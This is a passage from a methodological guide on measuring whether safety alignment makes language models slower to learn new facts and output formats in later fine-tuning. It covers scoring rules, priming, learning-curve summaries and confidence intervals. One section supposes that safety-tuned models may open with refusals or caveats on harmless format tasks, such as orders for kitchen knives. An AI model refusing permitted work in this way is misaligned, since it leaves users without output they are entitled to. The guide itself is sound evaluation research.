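The last question needs a second training document, which gives Korvany's year of birth without mentioning the bridge.

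A model may answer the direct question by continuing a familiar string of words. The paraphrase is harder because it shares few words with the document, and the reversed question is harder still. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites earlier research which found that fine-tuning on "A is B" does not teach a model "B is A". All three models could therefore score near zero on reversed questions, which would hide any loss of plasticity. To avoid this, the experimenter can also write some training documents that put Korvany first and the bridge second.

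A two-fact question is informative only if the model has already answered both of the single-fact questions correctly. If it can't name the designer of the bridge, its failure to give the designer's year of birth adds no information. The experimenter should score only the two-fact questions that meet this condition and report how many there are.

### Exact match, step by step

An exact-match score depends on its clean-up rules, which should remove only harmless differences. A workable set is:

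1. Generate the answer with greedy decoding and keep its first non-empty line.
2. Change every letter to lower case.
3. Delete punctuation, except for decimal points and minus signs in numbers.
4. Replace each run of spaces with one space, and delete spaces at the beginning and end.
5. Clean the reference answer in the same way, then give 1 point if the two strings are identical and 0 if they are not.

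The exact-match score is the average of these points over all questions. The exception in step 3 prevents 8.075 and 80.75 from both becoming 8075 and counting as the same answer. Some evaluators also delete "a", "an" and "the". Either choice is fine if it is the same for every model.

Here are four answers to the direct question about the Tannick Bridge, with a second score, F1, that gives partial credit:

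| Model's answer | After clean-up | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ilse KORVANY. | ilse korvany | 1 | 1.00 |
| The designer of the Tannick Bridge is Ilse Korvany. | the designer of the tannick bridge is ilse korvany | 0 | 0.36 |
| Korvany | korvany | 0 | 0.67 |
| Ilse Brandt | ilse brandt | 0 | 0.50 |

Exact match gives 25 percent. A human marker would probably accept three of the four answers and give 75.

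Full-sentence answers are the main danger for a plasticity test because exact match marks them wrong even when they contain the right fact. In the earlier example, the neutral control scored 40 out of 50 and the safety-tuned model scored 35. Suppose the safety-tuned model also gave 40 correct answers but put five of them in full sentences. Its lower score would look like a loss of plasticity, though it had learned just as much as the control. To prevent this, the experimenter can train all three models on short answers and ask for short answers in the prompt. *FineTuneBench* prompted its models to answer questions about the news with a single word or short phrase.

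A useful second score is whether the reference answer appears anywhere in the reply. This credits answers given inside sentences, but also replies that list Korvany among several candidates. If the two scores support different conclusions about the models, someone should read the answers.

### What the other scores miss

F1 combines precision, the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer:

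F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In the correct, full-sentence answer, two of the nine words match, so precision is 2/9, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.36. The wrong answer, "Ilse Brandt", has one matching word out of two, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.50, and it scores higher than the correct answer on F1. F1 is more useful for long answers, where partial credit is meaningful, than for names and numbers.

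Token accuracy is the share of positions at which the model produces the right token. If each digit is one token, a seven-digit phone number with one wrong digit scores 86 percent, even though the number is useless. An extra word at the beginning can also shift every later token and make a correct answer score near zero. Token accuracy is more useful for long sequences that almost no model reproduces perfectly, since exact match would give nearly every model zero.

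Another option is to measure the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. This probability can change long before the model's answer does, so it can reveal a difference between models early in training. But a higher probability does not guarantee a correct answer. Suppose two correct answers are each ten tokens long. In the first, the model gives nine of the tokens a probability of 0.99 and the remaining one 0.3, and a wrong token is more likely at that position. In the second, it gives every token a probability of 0.6. The average loss is 0.13 for the first answer and 0.51 for the second, and the whole-answer probabilities are 27 percent and 0.6 percent. Both measures are better for the first answer, but with greedy decoding the model produces only the second correctly.

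*How LoRA Remembers?* explains why a token probability of 0.5 matters. If the correct token's probability is above 0.5, it must be the most probable token, so greedy decoding will choose it. Below 0.5, where the loss is more than −ln(0.5), or about 0.69, another token may be more probable. The paper found runs in which average loss and token accuracy were both near zero. This can only happen if accuracy is measured while the model generates from its own earlier tokens, because if the evaluator supplied the correct ones, each wrong choice would have a loss of at least 0.69. When the model generates from its own tokens, one early mistake can make all the later tokens wrong. In the random-token tests with Qwen3-8B, a single position accounted for 28 percent of first errors.

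The study trained LoRA matrices on the instruction-tuned models Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B and scored PhoneBook by exact match. It averaged each result over tests whose answers totalled between about 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. With ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen scored 2.3 percent at rank 1, 55.5 percent at rank 8 and 100 percent at rank 64. Llama scored 0.5, 28.0 and 59.3 percent at the same ranks. Llama did better on sequences of random tokens, scored by token accuracy. It reached 94.7 percent at rank 16, while Qwen reached 47.7 percent even at rank 256.

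Llama and Qwen split text into tokens differently, so the same number of answer tokens held about 2.5 times as many phone numbers for Llama as for Qwen. The comparison therefore does not show that Qwen learns phone numbers better. A plasticity test on three models built from one starting checkpoint avoids this problem because the models share a tokenizer.

The paper also fitted a formula for how far training lowers the loss:

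loss reduction = C × rank^α ÷ length^β + b

Here length is the number of answer tokens, and C, α, β and b are constants fitted to each model and dataset. The formula explained at least 98 percent of the variation in the main tests, after the researchers left out runs with a final loss of 0.69 or less. An experimenter can use the formula to set the difficulty of a plasticity test. If all three models recall every phone number, the experimenter can add more numbers or lower the rank until the scores are low enough for any difference between the models to show.

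A model judge, a language model used to check whether an answer matches the reference, handles answers written as sentences or surnames much better than exact match. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge and found that it missed far fewer correct answers than exact string matching. But a judge can make mistakes, and its scoring may change when the provider updates it. If it accepts fluent sentences more readily, it will inflate the score of whichever model writes them. The experimenter should fix the judge's version, hide which model wrote each answer, and check a sample from each model by hand. Exact match remains a good main score because anyone can reproduce it exactly.

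### Memorising the text or knowing the fact

A model that can recite the document about the Tannick Bridge may still be unable to answer the paraphrased question. Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured the two abilities separately. To test verbatim memorisation, they gave the model the beginning of a document and checked whether it reproduced the last 50 tokens exactly. To test factual memorisation, they trained the model only on documents and then asked it questions about them.

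Researchers trained Llama and Gemma base models on batches with 5 percent fictional documents and 95 percent ordinary web text. When they raised the fictional share to 50 or 100 percent, the models seemed to memorise the wording without at any point getting better at predicting related documents. Training on fact sheets, which list the facts, produced the smallest gain on multiple-choice questions, even though the model had memorised most of the sheets. Training on varied documents worked better. A test that teaches each fact through one short sentence could therefore measure little besides how well the models memorise sentences.

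The most important result for a plasticity test concerns events that the model never trained on. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on documents about two-thirds of the events and kept the rest back:

| Multiple-choice questions about | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the training documents | 31.9% | 45.3% | 13.4 points |
| Events kept back | 30.5% | 43.4% | 12.9 points |

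The gain was almost as large for events the model had not been trained on. The answer choices partly explain this. "Western and Eastern" was an option in almost a third of the questions, and the model often ranked it first before training. Between 26 and 30 percent of the answers that training corrected were on questions where the model stopped ranking this option first. The stories may also have overlapped more than the researchers intended. Either way, most of the improvement came from learning what this kind of text and its answers look like.

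Anyone measuring a loss of plasticity should also leave some facts out of training, test the model on them afterward, and subtract the gain on those facts from the gain on the trained ones. Without this step, a safety-tuned model that is slower to pick up the style of the answers would seem slower to learn facts. The correction should be smaller for exact match than for multiple choice, because written answers to questions about random names are much harder to guess.

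Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, separated recitation from knowledge in another way. They invented people, each with a birthdate, birthplace, university, subject of study, employer and home city. Each fact could appear in many sentence patterns. For each person, they trained models on some patterns and tested them on others, so a model could not succeed by repeating a sentence it had seen.

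They also calculated the score a model could get if it knew nothing about any individual. If the people are spread evenly over 20 cities, a model that has learned only the list of cities will name the right one 5 percent of the time, and its average loss will be ln(20), or about 3.0. Only a better result is evidence that the model has learned something about individuals. The same calculation gives the score each model in a plasticity test could get by guessing.

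They trained their main model, a small one with 44 million parameters, from scratch. It learned in three phases. It quickly learned which cities and employers were common, then stayed at the no-knowledge level for a long time, and finally began to connect people with their facts. The length of the second, flat phase grew almost in proportion to the number of people. During this phase, the model was building the attention patterns that direct it to a person's name. The flat phase disappeared when the researchers supplied these patterns from a later checkpoint.

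A pretrained model already has much of this machinery, so its flat phase may be shorter or absent. If there is a flat phase, testing during it could show no difference between models because none of them has started to learn the facts. Testing shortly after it could make a model that left the phase slightly sooner appear far ahead. This is another reason to plot the whole learning curve.

One of the study's results also suggests that earlier training doesn't always reduce plasticity. When the researchers changed the training data at regular intervals, the model learned facts about new people more easily as training went on. However, the data was the same kind of material throughout, which is very different from training a model on new facts after safety alignment.

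### FineTuneBench and what came after

*FineTuneBench* was an early attempt to compare how well commercial models learn through fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned three OpenAI models and two Google models on news, fictional people, changed medical guidelines and renamed functions in computer code. The dataset has 625 training questions and 1,075 test questions. These were the OpenAI models' results on fictional people, in percent:

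| Questions | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training questions | 100 | 99 | 91 |
| Rephrased | 89 | 35 | 19 |
| Comparing two people, before training | 37 | 35 | 34 |
| Comparing two people, after training | 30 | 29 | 39 |

GPT-4o had memorised 91 percent of the training questions but answered only 19 percent correctly when they were reworded. The comparison questions, such as whether one person is heavier than another, required a yes or no. Random guessing would average 50 percent on these, so the low scores probably have causes besides missing knowledge. Changed facts were harder than new ones. On code, no model answered more than 18 percent of the rephrased questions correctly. These scores are somewhat inflated because the paper reports each model's best result across all training lengths.

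The two Gemini models learned almost nothing new. They correctly answered at most 6 percent of the training questions about news and fictional people, and most of their replies about fictional people said that no such person was known. Wu and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuning was too weak to override the earlier instruction tuning. That would be a kind of loss of plasticity, but they had no control model to test this. Google's service may instead have trained the models less effectively.

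All five models are now old, but learning from documents is still difficult. *KItCAT* (2026) trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on four collections of documents using ordinary next-token prediction. The model then scored an average of 17.6 percent on questions about them, as graded by a model judge. It scored 13.6 percent on questions about 24 fictitious companies and 29.7 percent on the easier of two technical manuals. These figures aren't directly comparable with those in *FineTuneBench*, whose models trained on questions and answers. Still, they suggest that scores may be low in a plasticity test based on documents, and that a difference of a few percentage points could be a large share of what the control learned.

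*The Future of Facts* finds that models become able to recall a fact and to recognise it at different points in training, and that the order is the same across model families and sizes. At a given training step, a safety-tuned model could therefore match the control on multiple-choice questions but trail it on written answers, or the reverse.

### Facts that spread and facts that disappear

After learning a new fact, a model can wrongly apply it to other questions. In *FineTuneBench*, a model learned that the temperature at the start of a baseball game in Los Angeles on September 8, 2024 was 103 degrees. When asked the same question with a future year, the model still answered 103 degrees.

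Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It*, studied this spread at Google DeepMind and called it priming. They created 1,320 short texts, each built around one of 12 keywords for colours, places, jobs or foods. One text linked the colour vermilion with joy. After learning it, the model began to describe sand, polluted water and human skin as vermilion. For each text, the researchers compared the keyword's probability before and after training:

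priming score = average of (probability after ÷ probability before) over unrelated prompts on the same theme

A memorisation score uses the same ratio for the original text. For example, if the probability of "vermilion" after a prompt about sand rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio for that prompt is 100.

The keyword's probability before training predicted how much priming would occur. Priming was common when the model had assigned the keyword a probability below about 1 in 1,000 in its original context, and rare above that level. It appeared after only three presentations of a text, even when they were 20 training batches apart. Invented facts are surprising by design, so a plasticity test that uses them is likely to cause priming.

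Priming can also inflate the test score. A model that answers "Ilse Korvany" to every question about a bridge will get the Tannick Bridge right. The experimenter should also ask who designed several real bridges and count how often each model gives an invented name. If safety alignment has changed how surprising the new material is to a model, the models may differ in how often they apply the new facts to unrelated questions, as well as in how many they learn.

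The researchers found two ways to limit priming while keeping most of the memorisation. Rewriting a text so that it leads up to the surprising word in smaller steps cut the median priming score by 75 percent in PaLM 2 and by about half in Gemma and Llama. Discarding the largest 8 percent of weight updates cut the score by 96 percent in PaLM 2.

New training can also erase old facts. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their model on new people, its knowledge of the original people collapsed within the first few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in data about the original people helped the model recover this knowledge but didn't prevent the initial drop.

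*RoCo-ACE* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trade-off in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles images and text. Supervised fine-tuning on recent news and people raised the model's accuracy on that material from 16.4 to 20.1 percent, but its average on six tests of other abilities, including one safety test, fell from 57.2 to 31.8. Another method trained the model on its own answers, with guidance from a copy that was given the correct ones. With this method, the model reached 20.9 percent on the new material and its average on the other tests was 55.1, so learning the new facts did not require a large loss of other abilities.

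To check for such losses, the experimenter should choose real facts that all three models knew at the start and ask about them at every point on the learning curve. A separate run on ordinary text, without any new facts, shows how much of the loss comes from training itself. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that their model became worse at predicting the answers to real trivia questions as it trained on the fictional documents, but it declined similarly when trained on web text alone.

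*AutoDataBench* keeps its questions about older knowledge hidden until it has chosen a checkpoint by accuracy on the new facts.

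## Testing whether a model learns new instructions and formats

People also fine-tune models to change the form of their answers. A hospital may want every reply to follow its record layout, and a software company may want a short command to produce a particular kind of report. To test whether safety alignment makes this harder to learn, the experimenter teaches all three models an invented format and checks whether they can use it on new content.

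### Following a format and learning one

A user can describe a format in the prompt, but plasticity is involved only when a developer trains the model on examples until it uses the format without a description.

IFEval is the best-known test of how precisely a model follows instructions. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced it with 541 prompts and 25 types of rule that a short program can check, such as a minimum number of sentences, a ban on commas or an answer entirely in JSON. Every prompt states its rules in full, so a model that already understands them can pass without learning anything.

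A high IFEval score doesn't guarantee that a model can follow unfamiliar rules. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) introduced IFBench, a test of 58 new rules, such as keeping a two-to-one ratio of statements to questions. Tülu 3, an open model with eight billion parameters, scored 82.4 percent on IFEval but 28.9 percent on IFBench. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time, also scored below 50 percent on IFBench. The researchers concluded that most models had overfitted to IFEval's small set of rules.

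IFEval can still help with a plasticity test. Running it before and after the later training shows whether learning a new format damaged the model's ability to follow other instructions. The experimenter can also reuse its checking programs. For example, the program that checks for commas can test models trained to avoid them whenever a request ends with an invented word, with no mention of the rule in the prompt. *LIFT* (2026) offers newer material of this kind, with a training set, code for generating more prompts, and rules about content as well as form.

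### Material that the models have not seen

At least four kinds of material suit the test:

| Material | What the model has to learn | Example of correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Invented markup | Put place names between percent signs and days between carets | %Velmoor% reopened its bridge on ^Saturday^. |
| Fixed record layout | Give the type, name, years of work in four digits, and material, in that order | bridge/Tannick/0002/steel |
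| Invented command | Do something specific whenever a made-up word appears | A record, as in the worked example below |
| Structured-data task | Turn an ordinary sentence into a record with named fields | inform(name[Dirt: Showdown], release_year[2012]) |

The last example is a shortened record from ViGGO, the video-game dataset. ViGGO belongs to GEM, a collection of text-generation tasks. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* recommends GEM as a source of tasks that turn text into data. The paper's own ViGGO test used only 300 training and 200 test examples. GEM's datasets are closer to real work than an invented command, but they are public, so a model may have seen them in pretraining.

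In *LoRA Land*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) used ViGGO the other way round, giving models a record and asking for a sentence. This tests how well a model writes more than whether it can keep to a strict layout, but their results still show how measurements of learning can mislead. They fine-tuned ten models on 31 tasks with the same settings. The table gives results for Llama-2-7b and its chat version on three tasks that turn data into text. Scores are ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words shared with the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1.

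| Dataset | Base model before | Base model after | Gain | Chat model before | Chat model after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViGGO | 0.141 | 0.469 | 0.328 | 0.356 | 0.463 | 0.107 |
| E2E | 0.087 | 0.541 | 0.454 | 0.442 | 0.538 | 0.096 |
| WebNLG | 0.148 | 0.666 | 0.518 | 0.563 | 0.673 | 0.110 |

The base model gained three to five times as much as the chat model, but their final scores never differed by more than 0.007. The chat model gained less because it started higher, so comparing only the gains would wrongly suggest that it had lost most of its ability to learn. Comparing only final scores can also mislead, because a model that starts higher may finish higher without learning more. Testing on material where every model starts at zero avoids both problems, because the final score then equals the gain.

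### Checking that the models fail before training

As with facts, the experimenter gives all three models the test before the later training, without explaining the format. If any of them succeeds, the format is too easy to guess. A model could probably guess that a command called "shout" turns text into capitals, so a command's name should not hint at what it does.

The experimenter then repeats the test with the rule and two examples in the prompt. The models should now succeed, which would show that they can follow the rule once they know it. *From Style to Facts* (Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab, 2025) used a strict version of this check, keeping a test item only if the model got it right in all five attempts with the information in the prompt. Without such a check, a model that fails after training because the task is too hard for it could be mistaken for one that learns poorly.

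Before training, two models can both score zero on exact match even though one is closer to the required format. One may write a long paragraph while the other produces a neat record with the wrong field names. The experimenter should therefore also score the parts of each answer before training, as described below.

### A made-up command, from training to test

Suppose the invented command is "zorv". It turns a delivery request into a record with three fields: qof for the item, ril for the quantity and dax for the day. If the request doesn't mention a day, the dax field contains a dash. The training examples don't include these rules, so each model has to infer them.

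| Use | Message | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Training | zorv Please send 12 lamps on Tuesday. | {qof[lamps] ril[12] dax[Tuesday]} |
| Training | zorv We need 7 ropes. | {qof[ropes] ril[7] dax[-]} |
| Training | Please send 12 lamps on Tuesday. | Twelve lamps will arrive on Tuesday. |
| Test | zorv Could Friday's van bring 48 kettles? | {qof[kettles] ril[48] dax[Friday]} |
| Test | zorv 23 violins, please. | {qof[violins] ril[23] dax[-]} |
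| Test | Could Friday's van bring 48 kettles? | Any sensible reply without a record |

The third training example and the last test item leave out the command. Without them, a model could get full marks by answering every message with a record, and the experimenter could not tell whether it had learned what "zorv" does.

The test messages should use different items and wording from the training messages. The range of quantities also matters. Pyatkin and colleagues trained models on rules such as a maximum number of sentences, using limits between 20 and 40, then tested them with limits between 1 and 20. These models consistently did worse than models trained and tested on the same range. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the same range, and often better. For "zorv", the experimenter could use quantities up to 40 in training and up to 99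 in the test, then report separate scores for quantities up to 40 and above 40, because a model that succeeds only on the smaller quantities has learned only part of the rule.

One command is a small sample of what a model might have to learn. It is better to invent several dozen, each with its own field names and effect, and teach them all in the same run, so that the score depends less on the quirks of any single command.

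### Scoring the output

The clean-up rules for facts would ruin this test because they delete punctuation. Here is the correct record for the kettles, followed by one with a misplaced bracket:

- {qof[kettles] ril[48] dax[Friday]}
- {qof[kettles] ril[48 dax[Friday]]}

In the second record, the bracket that should close after 48 is at the end, so a program that expects the correct layout couldn't read it. But once the punctuation is gone, both records become "qofkettles ril48 daxfriday", and the broken one gets full marks. For a format test, exact match should preserve punctuation and capital letters and ignore only spaces and line breaks at the beginning and end. It should also cover the whole response rather than the first line, since extra text is also an error.

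Strict exact match suits a task like this one, which has a single correct output that a program has to read. It doesn't show why a model failed, so the experimenter needs three more scores. The output parses if it consists only of braces around three groups, each with a name and a value in square brackets. The fields are right if qof, ril and dax appear in that order, and the content is right if kettles, 48 and Friday do. For the field and content checks, the scoring program replaces all brackets and braces with spaces so it can still find the names and values in a broken record.

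| Output | Exact match | Parses | Fields right | Content right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {qof[kettles] ril[48] dax[Friday]} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {qof[kettles] ril[48 dax[Friday]]} | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| {item[kettles] count[48] day[Friday]} | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| {qof[kettles] ril[84] dax[Friday]} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sure, here is the record: {qof[kettles] ril[48] dax[Friday]} | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Four of the five outputs fail exact match, each for a different reason. If the safety-tuned model mostly makes the mistake in the third output, it has trouble learning the new names. If it mostly makes the mistake in the fifth, it has learned the format but adds an introduction.

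Exact match also magnifies small differences, because every part has to be right. Suppose the neutral control gets each of the three parts right 97 percent of the time, the safety-tuned model does so 94 percent of the time, and errors in different parts are independent. Their exact-match scores will be about 0.97³ = 91 percent and 0.94³ = 83 percent, so a 3-point gap in each part becomes an 8-point gap overall. A reader who sees only the exact-match gap may overestimate how much the safety-tuned model failed to learn. IFEval has the same property when it scores whole prompts. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4 followed 83.6 percent of the individual rules but met all the rules in only 76.9 percent of the prompts.

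An evaluator may also give a response zero for certain errors, no matter how many other rules it follows. *Jais 2* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centric models, does this when a response is in the wrong language, incoherent or very repetitive. A company whose software rejects output that doesn't parse could reasonably score such output zero too.

The content score is needed because a model can satisfy a format while getting worse at the task itself. Pyatkin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a version of Tülu 3 to follow format rules. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

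Some formats allow more than one correct output. The order of fields in a JSON object usually doesn't matter, so exact match would reject correct answers that order them differently. The experimenter should instead have a program read both records and compare them field by field. Word overlap is a poor substitute because it can miss swapped values. If a model writes that a game runs on Linux but not on Mac, when the opposite is true, every word still matches and ROUGE-1 gives a perfect score. Common versions of ROUGE also ignore punctuation, so a misplaced bracket doesn't lower the score.

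### Why format and fact scores need to stay apart

Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab tried to explain why fine-tuning seems to work well for style and badly for facts. They began by fine-tuning Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with LoRA in two experiments, one on style and one on facts.

To test style, they took 1,500 short conversations and had the chatbot's replies rewritten in ten tones, including formal, sarcastic and melancholic. They trained three models on each tone, using roughly 500 to 700 conversations per model. Another Gemini model then received ten replies to the same new prompt, one in each tone, and had to match each reply to its tone. It matched 96.3 percent of the replies correctly and got all ten right 94.7 percent of the time.

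In a test of learning new facts, three models were trained on 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sport in 2024, after their knowledge cutoff. They answered only 11 percent of the questions about these articles correctly.

Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab reject the explanation that models can learn styles but not facts, because the two experiments differed in several other ways. A tone contains very little information, while the articles contained hundreds of facts, many of them numbers. The style models were also trained on conversations and tested in the same form, whereas the fact models were trained on articles and then had to answer questions.

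To separate these influences, the researchers trained nearly 700 more models and gave each six kinds of test. They varied the number of facts (20, 200 or 4,000), the type of fact, the form of the training text, and whether the facts concerned a real entity, a fictional one or a character that the model was supposed to play. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of facts grew, even though the amount of training data grew with it. Numbers were harder to learn than other facts. Training on questions and answers worked much better than training on articles, even when the test was to fill in a blank in an article. After the researchers accounted for the other differences, a model learned facts about the character it was playing no more easily than facts about the outside world.

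These results give two reasons not to average format and fact scores in a plasticity test. First, an average can hide opposite effects. Suppose the neutral control scores 96 percent on formats and 20 percent on facts, while the safety-tuned model scores 86 and 30. Both average 58, so safety tuning appears to cause no loss of plasticity, although the safety-tuned model is 10 points worse on formats and 10 points better on facts. Second, the average depends on choices unrelated to safety alignment. Teaching 4,000 facts instead of 20, or using articles instead of questions, would lower the fact score and therefore the average.

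The same results make it risky to directly compare how much safety alignment harms fact learning and format learning. If fact learning seems to suffer more, the facts may have been harder to learn. A fairer comparison would use fifty invented facts and fifty invented commands, both taught through short questions and answers, with about the same amount of text for each.

The study provides limited evidence about formats. A tone is much less strict than a record layout, because a reply can be recognisably sarcastic in many ways. A language model also did the grading. The experiments didn't vary safety training, so they can't show whether it affects either kind of learning.

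### When habits from safety training get in the way

Safety tuning can teach a model to open with a refusal, add a caveat, or keep the same polite tone whatever the request. These habits could make the model fail a strict format test even after it has learned the format. None of the studies described here tests this hypothesis.

This could happen at the first token. A "zorv" record has to begin with an opening brace. Suppose that after the later training, the neutral control gives the brace a probability of 0.55, while the safety-tuned model gives it 0.45 and gives 0.50 to "I", the usual start of a refusal. Under greedy decoding, the control begins with the brace and the safety-tuned model begins with "I". If this happens on every test item, and both models can complete the record perfectly once it has begun, the control scores 100 percent and the safety-tuned model scores zero, even though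 their probabilities for the brace differ by only 0.10.

Research on ordinary instruction tuning makes the idea plausible. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, compared the token probabilities of base models with those of versions they had tuned to follow instructions. With LoRA, the largest changes came in the first 5 percent of each sentence, while full fine-tuning spread the changes more evenly. If safety tuning also acts mainly on openings, it would affect the part of a response where a strict format is most fragile. But they did not study safety alignment, and their finding could equally count against the hypothesis. If LoRA changes openings so easily, a short round of later training may be enough to make a model begin its response with a brace instead of a refusal.

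The experimenter can test for this by supplying the opening brace and letting each model write the rest. If the gap between the safety-tuned model and the control disappears, the safety-tuned model knew the format but started its answers wrongly. If the gap remains, the model probably learned the format less well. The experimenter should report the score with the brace supplied alongside the ordinary score, because a user who gets a refusal instead of a record has a problem whatever the cause.

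IFEval's loose score similarly allows for extra text. It checks up to eight versions of each response, made by removing asterisks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these, and gives credit if any version follows the rule. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) gives the example of a response with a polite introduction before correct JSON, which fails strict scoring but passes loose scoring. Zhou and colleagues warn that loose scoring can be too generous. For example, an answer that exceeds a word limit may pass after the program removes a line.

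The neutral control helps distinguish the effects of safety alignment from those of general assistant style. If the control was trained on ordinary helpful answers, it may also begin with "Sure, here is the record". If it adds such introductions as often as the safety-tuned model does, the cause is probably general assistant style rather than the safety content. Refusals and caveats that appear only in the safety-tuned model suggest that safety alignment is the cause.

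The experimenter can also add harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as an order for 30 kitchen knives or 12 bottles of bleach, and compare the model's responses with its responses to orders for kettles. If the safety-tuned model writes perfect records for kettles and refuses the knives, it has learned the command but doesn't apply it to every item.

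## Calculating the cost and ruling out other explanations

Suppose an experimenter teaches the same 200 new facts to the starting checkpoint, the neutral control and the safety-tuned model. Before training, none of the models could answer any of the test questions. The table gives their exact-match scores during training. All numbers in this example are invented.

| Steps | Starting checkpoint | Neutral control | Safety-tuned model | Plasticity cost |
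|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | 18% | 12% | 6 points |
| 100 | 45% | 42% | 31% | 11 points |
| 200 | 75% | 72% | 60% | 12 points |
| 400 | 90% | 89% | 86% | 3 points |

At 200 steps, the safety-tuned model is 15 points behind the starting checkpoint. Extra training alone accounts for 3 of those points. The safety data accounts for the other 12, which are the plasticity cost. By step 400, the plasticity cost has fallen to 3 points.

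The safety-tuned model reaches 60 percent at step 200. If the control's score rises in a straight line between steps 100 and 200, it gets there at about step 160:

100 + 100 × (60 − 42) ÷ (72 − 42) = 160

The safety-tuned model therefore needs about 40 more steps, or 25 percent more training, to reach the same score.

### Four summaries of the same curves

It is tempting to reduce the two learning curves to one number. Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, compared several ways of doing this for systems that learn one task after another. They concluded that no single measure is enough, because a method can win on some and lose on others. The same happens here:

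| Measure | Neutral control | Safety-tuned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score, at step 400 | 89% | 86% | Safety-tuned model 3 points lower |
| Gain from step 200 to step 400 | 17 points | 26 points | Safety-tuned model 9 points higher |
| Steps to reach 60% | 160 | 200 | Safety-tuned model 40 steps slower |
| Average height of the curve | 59.4% | 51.3% | Safety-tuned model 8.1 points lower |

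The final score makes the cost look small because it ignores how long each model took.

Gain measured from the start of training is the same as the final score here, but gain measured over a later stretch can be badly misleading. Between steps 200 and 400, the safety-tuned model improved more than the control only because it had more left to learn.

How much slower the safety-tuned model learns depends on the threshold used to measure it. Using linear interpolation between tests, the safety-tuned model needs about 30 percent more steps than the control to reach the 30 percent threshold, and about 20 percent more to reach the 80 percent threshold. The control reaches 88 percent just before step 400, and the safety-tuned model doesn't reach it. Reporting several thresholds avoids giving too much weight to one arbitrary choice.

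The average height is the area under the learning curve divided by the number of steps. It is higher when a model learns quickly and when its final level is high. *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* (2018) introduced a similar measure, the Learning Curve Area, and *Recent Advances of Foundation Language Models-based Continual Learning* (2024) notes that two models with similar accuracy can differ greatly on it. But the average height depends on when training stops. If both models stayed at their step-400 scores until step 1,000, the difference in average height would shrink from 8.1 points to 5.0.

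Some researchers also adjust the area for how much room there was to improve. *Continual World* (2021), a robotics benchmark, uses this formula:

adjusted difference = (model's area − reference area) ÷ (1 − reference area)

Each area here is an average height between 0 and 1. With the control as the reference, the adjusted difference for the 200 facts is (0.513 − 0.594) ÷ (1 − 0.594), or about −0.20. Now suppose the experimenter also teaches an easy format, on which the control averages 0.95 and the safety-tuned model 0.92. The plain difference is only 3 points, compared with about 8 for the facts, but the adjusted difference is −0.60, three times as large as for the facts. *How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation* (2026) warns that the two measures may rank methods differently. It excludes tasks on which the reference is close to perfect, because the ratio becomes unstable.

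The safest course is to publish the whole curve and choose one main measure before seeing the results.

### Ceiling effects

The cost in the example falls from 12 points to 3, but part of that fall may come from the test itself. No model can score above 100 percent, so the scores have to converge as the models approach it.

Odds, the number of correct answers per wrong one, are less compressed near the top than percentages are. At step 200 the control has 144 correct answers and 56 wrong ones, so its odds are 2.6. The safety-tuned model's odds are 1.5, which gives a ratio of 1.7. At step 400 the odds are 8.1 and 6.1, a ratio of 1.3. The gap in log odds falls by about half between the two steps, while the gap in percentage points falls by three quarters.

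Neither scale is the correct one. A harder test, for example with 2,000 facts instead of 200, would be more informative. If the safety-tuned model still catches up with the control, it was only slower, but if it levels off well below the control, it has a lasting loss that the smaller test was too easy to show. The same problem exists at the bottom of the scale, where a 6-point gap at step 50 means the safety-tuned model has learned a third fewer facts than the control.

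### How certain the gap is

The experimenter has tested only 200 facts, and another 200 might have given a different gap. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas. If the two models' results are independent, an approximate 95 percent interval extends this far on either side of the gap:

1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two scores as fractions, and n is the number of questions. At step 200 the scores are 0.72 and 0.60, and the gap is 12 ± 9 points, or 3 to 21. At step 400 the gap is 3 ± 6.5 points, or −3.5 to 9.5.

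The interval at step 200 excludes zero, so the choice of questions probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The interval at step 400 includes zero, but it also includes a gap of 9 points, so it doesn't show that the safety-tuned model has caught up. To claim that, the experimenter would need to decide beforehand how large a gap is negligible, then get an interval entirely within that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes such limits in advance. Here, 200 questions are too few for a limit of 5 points.

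#### Comparing the models question by question

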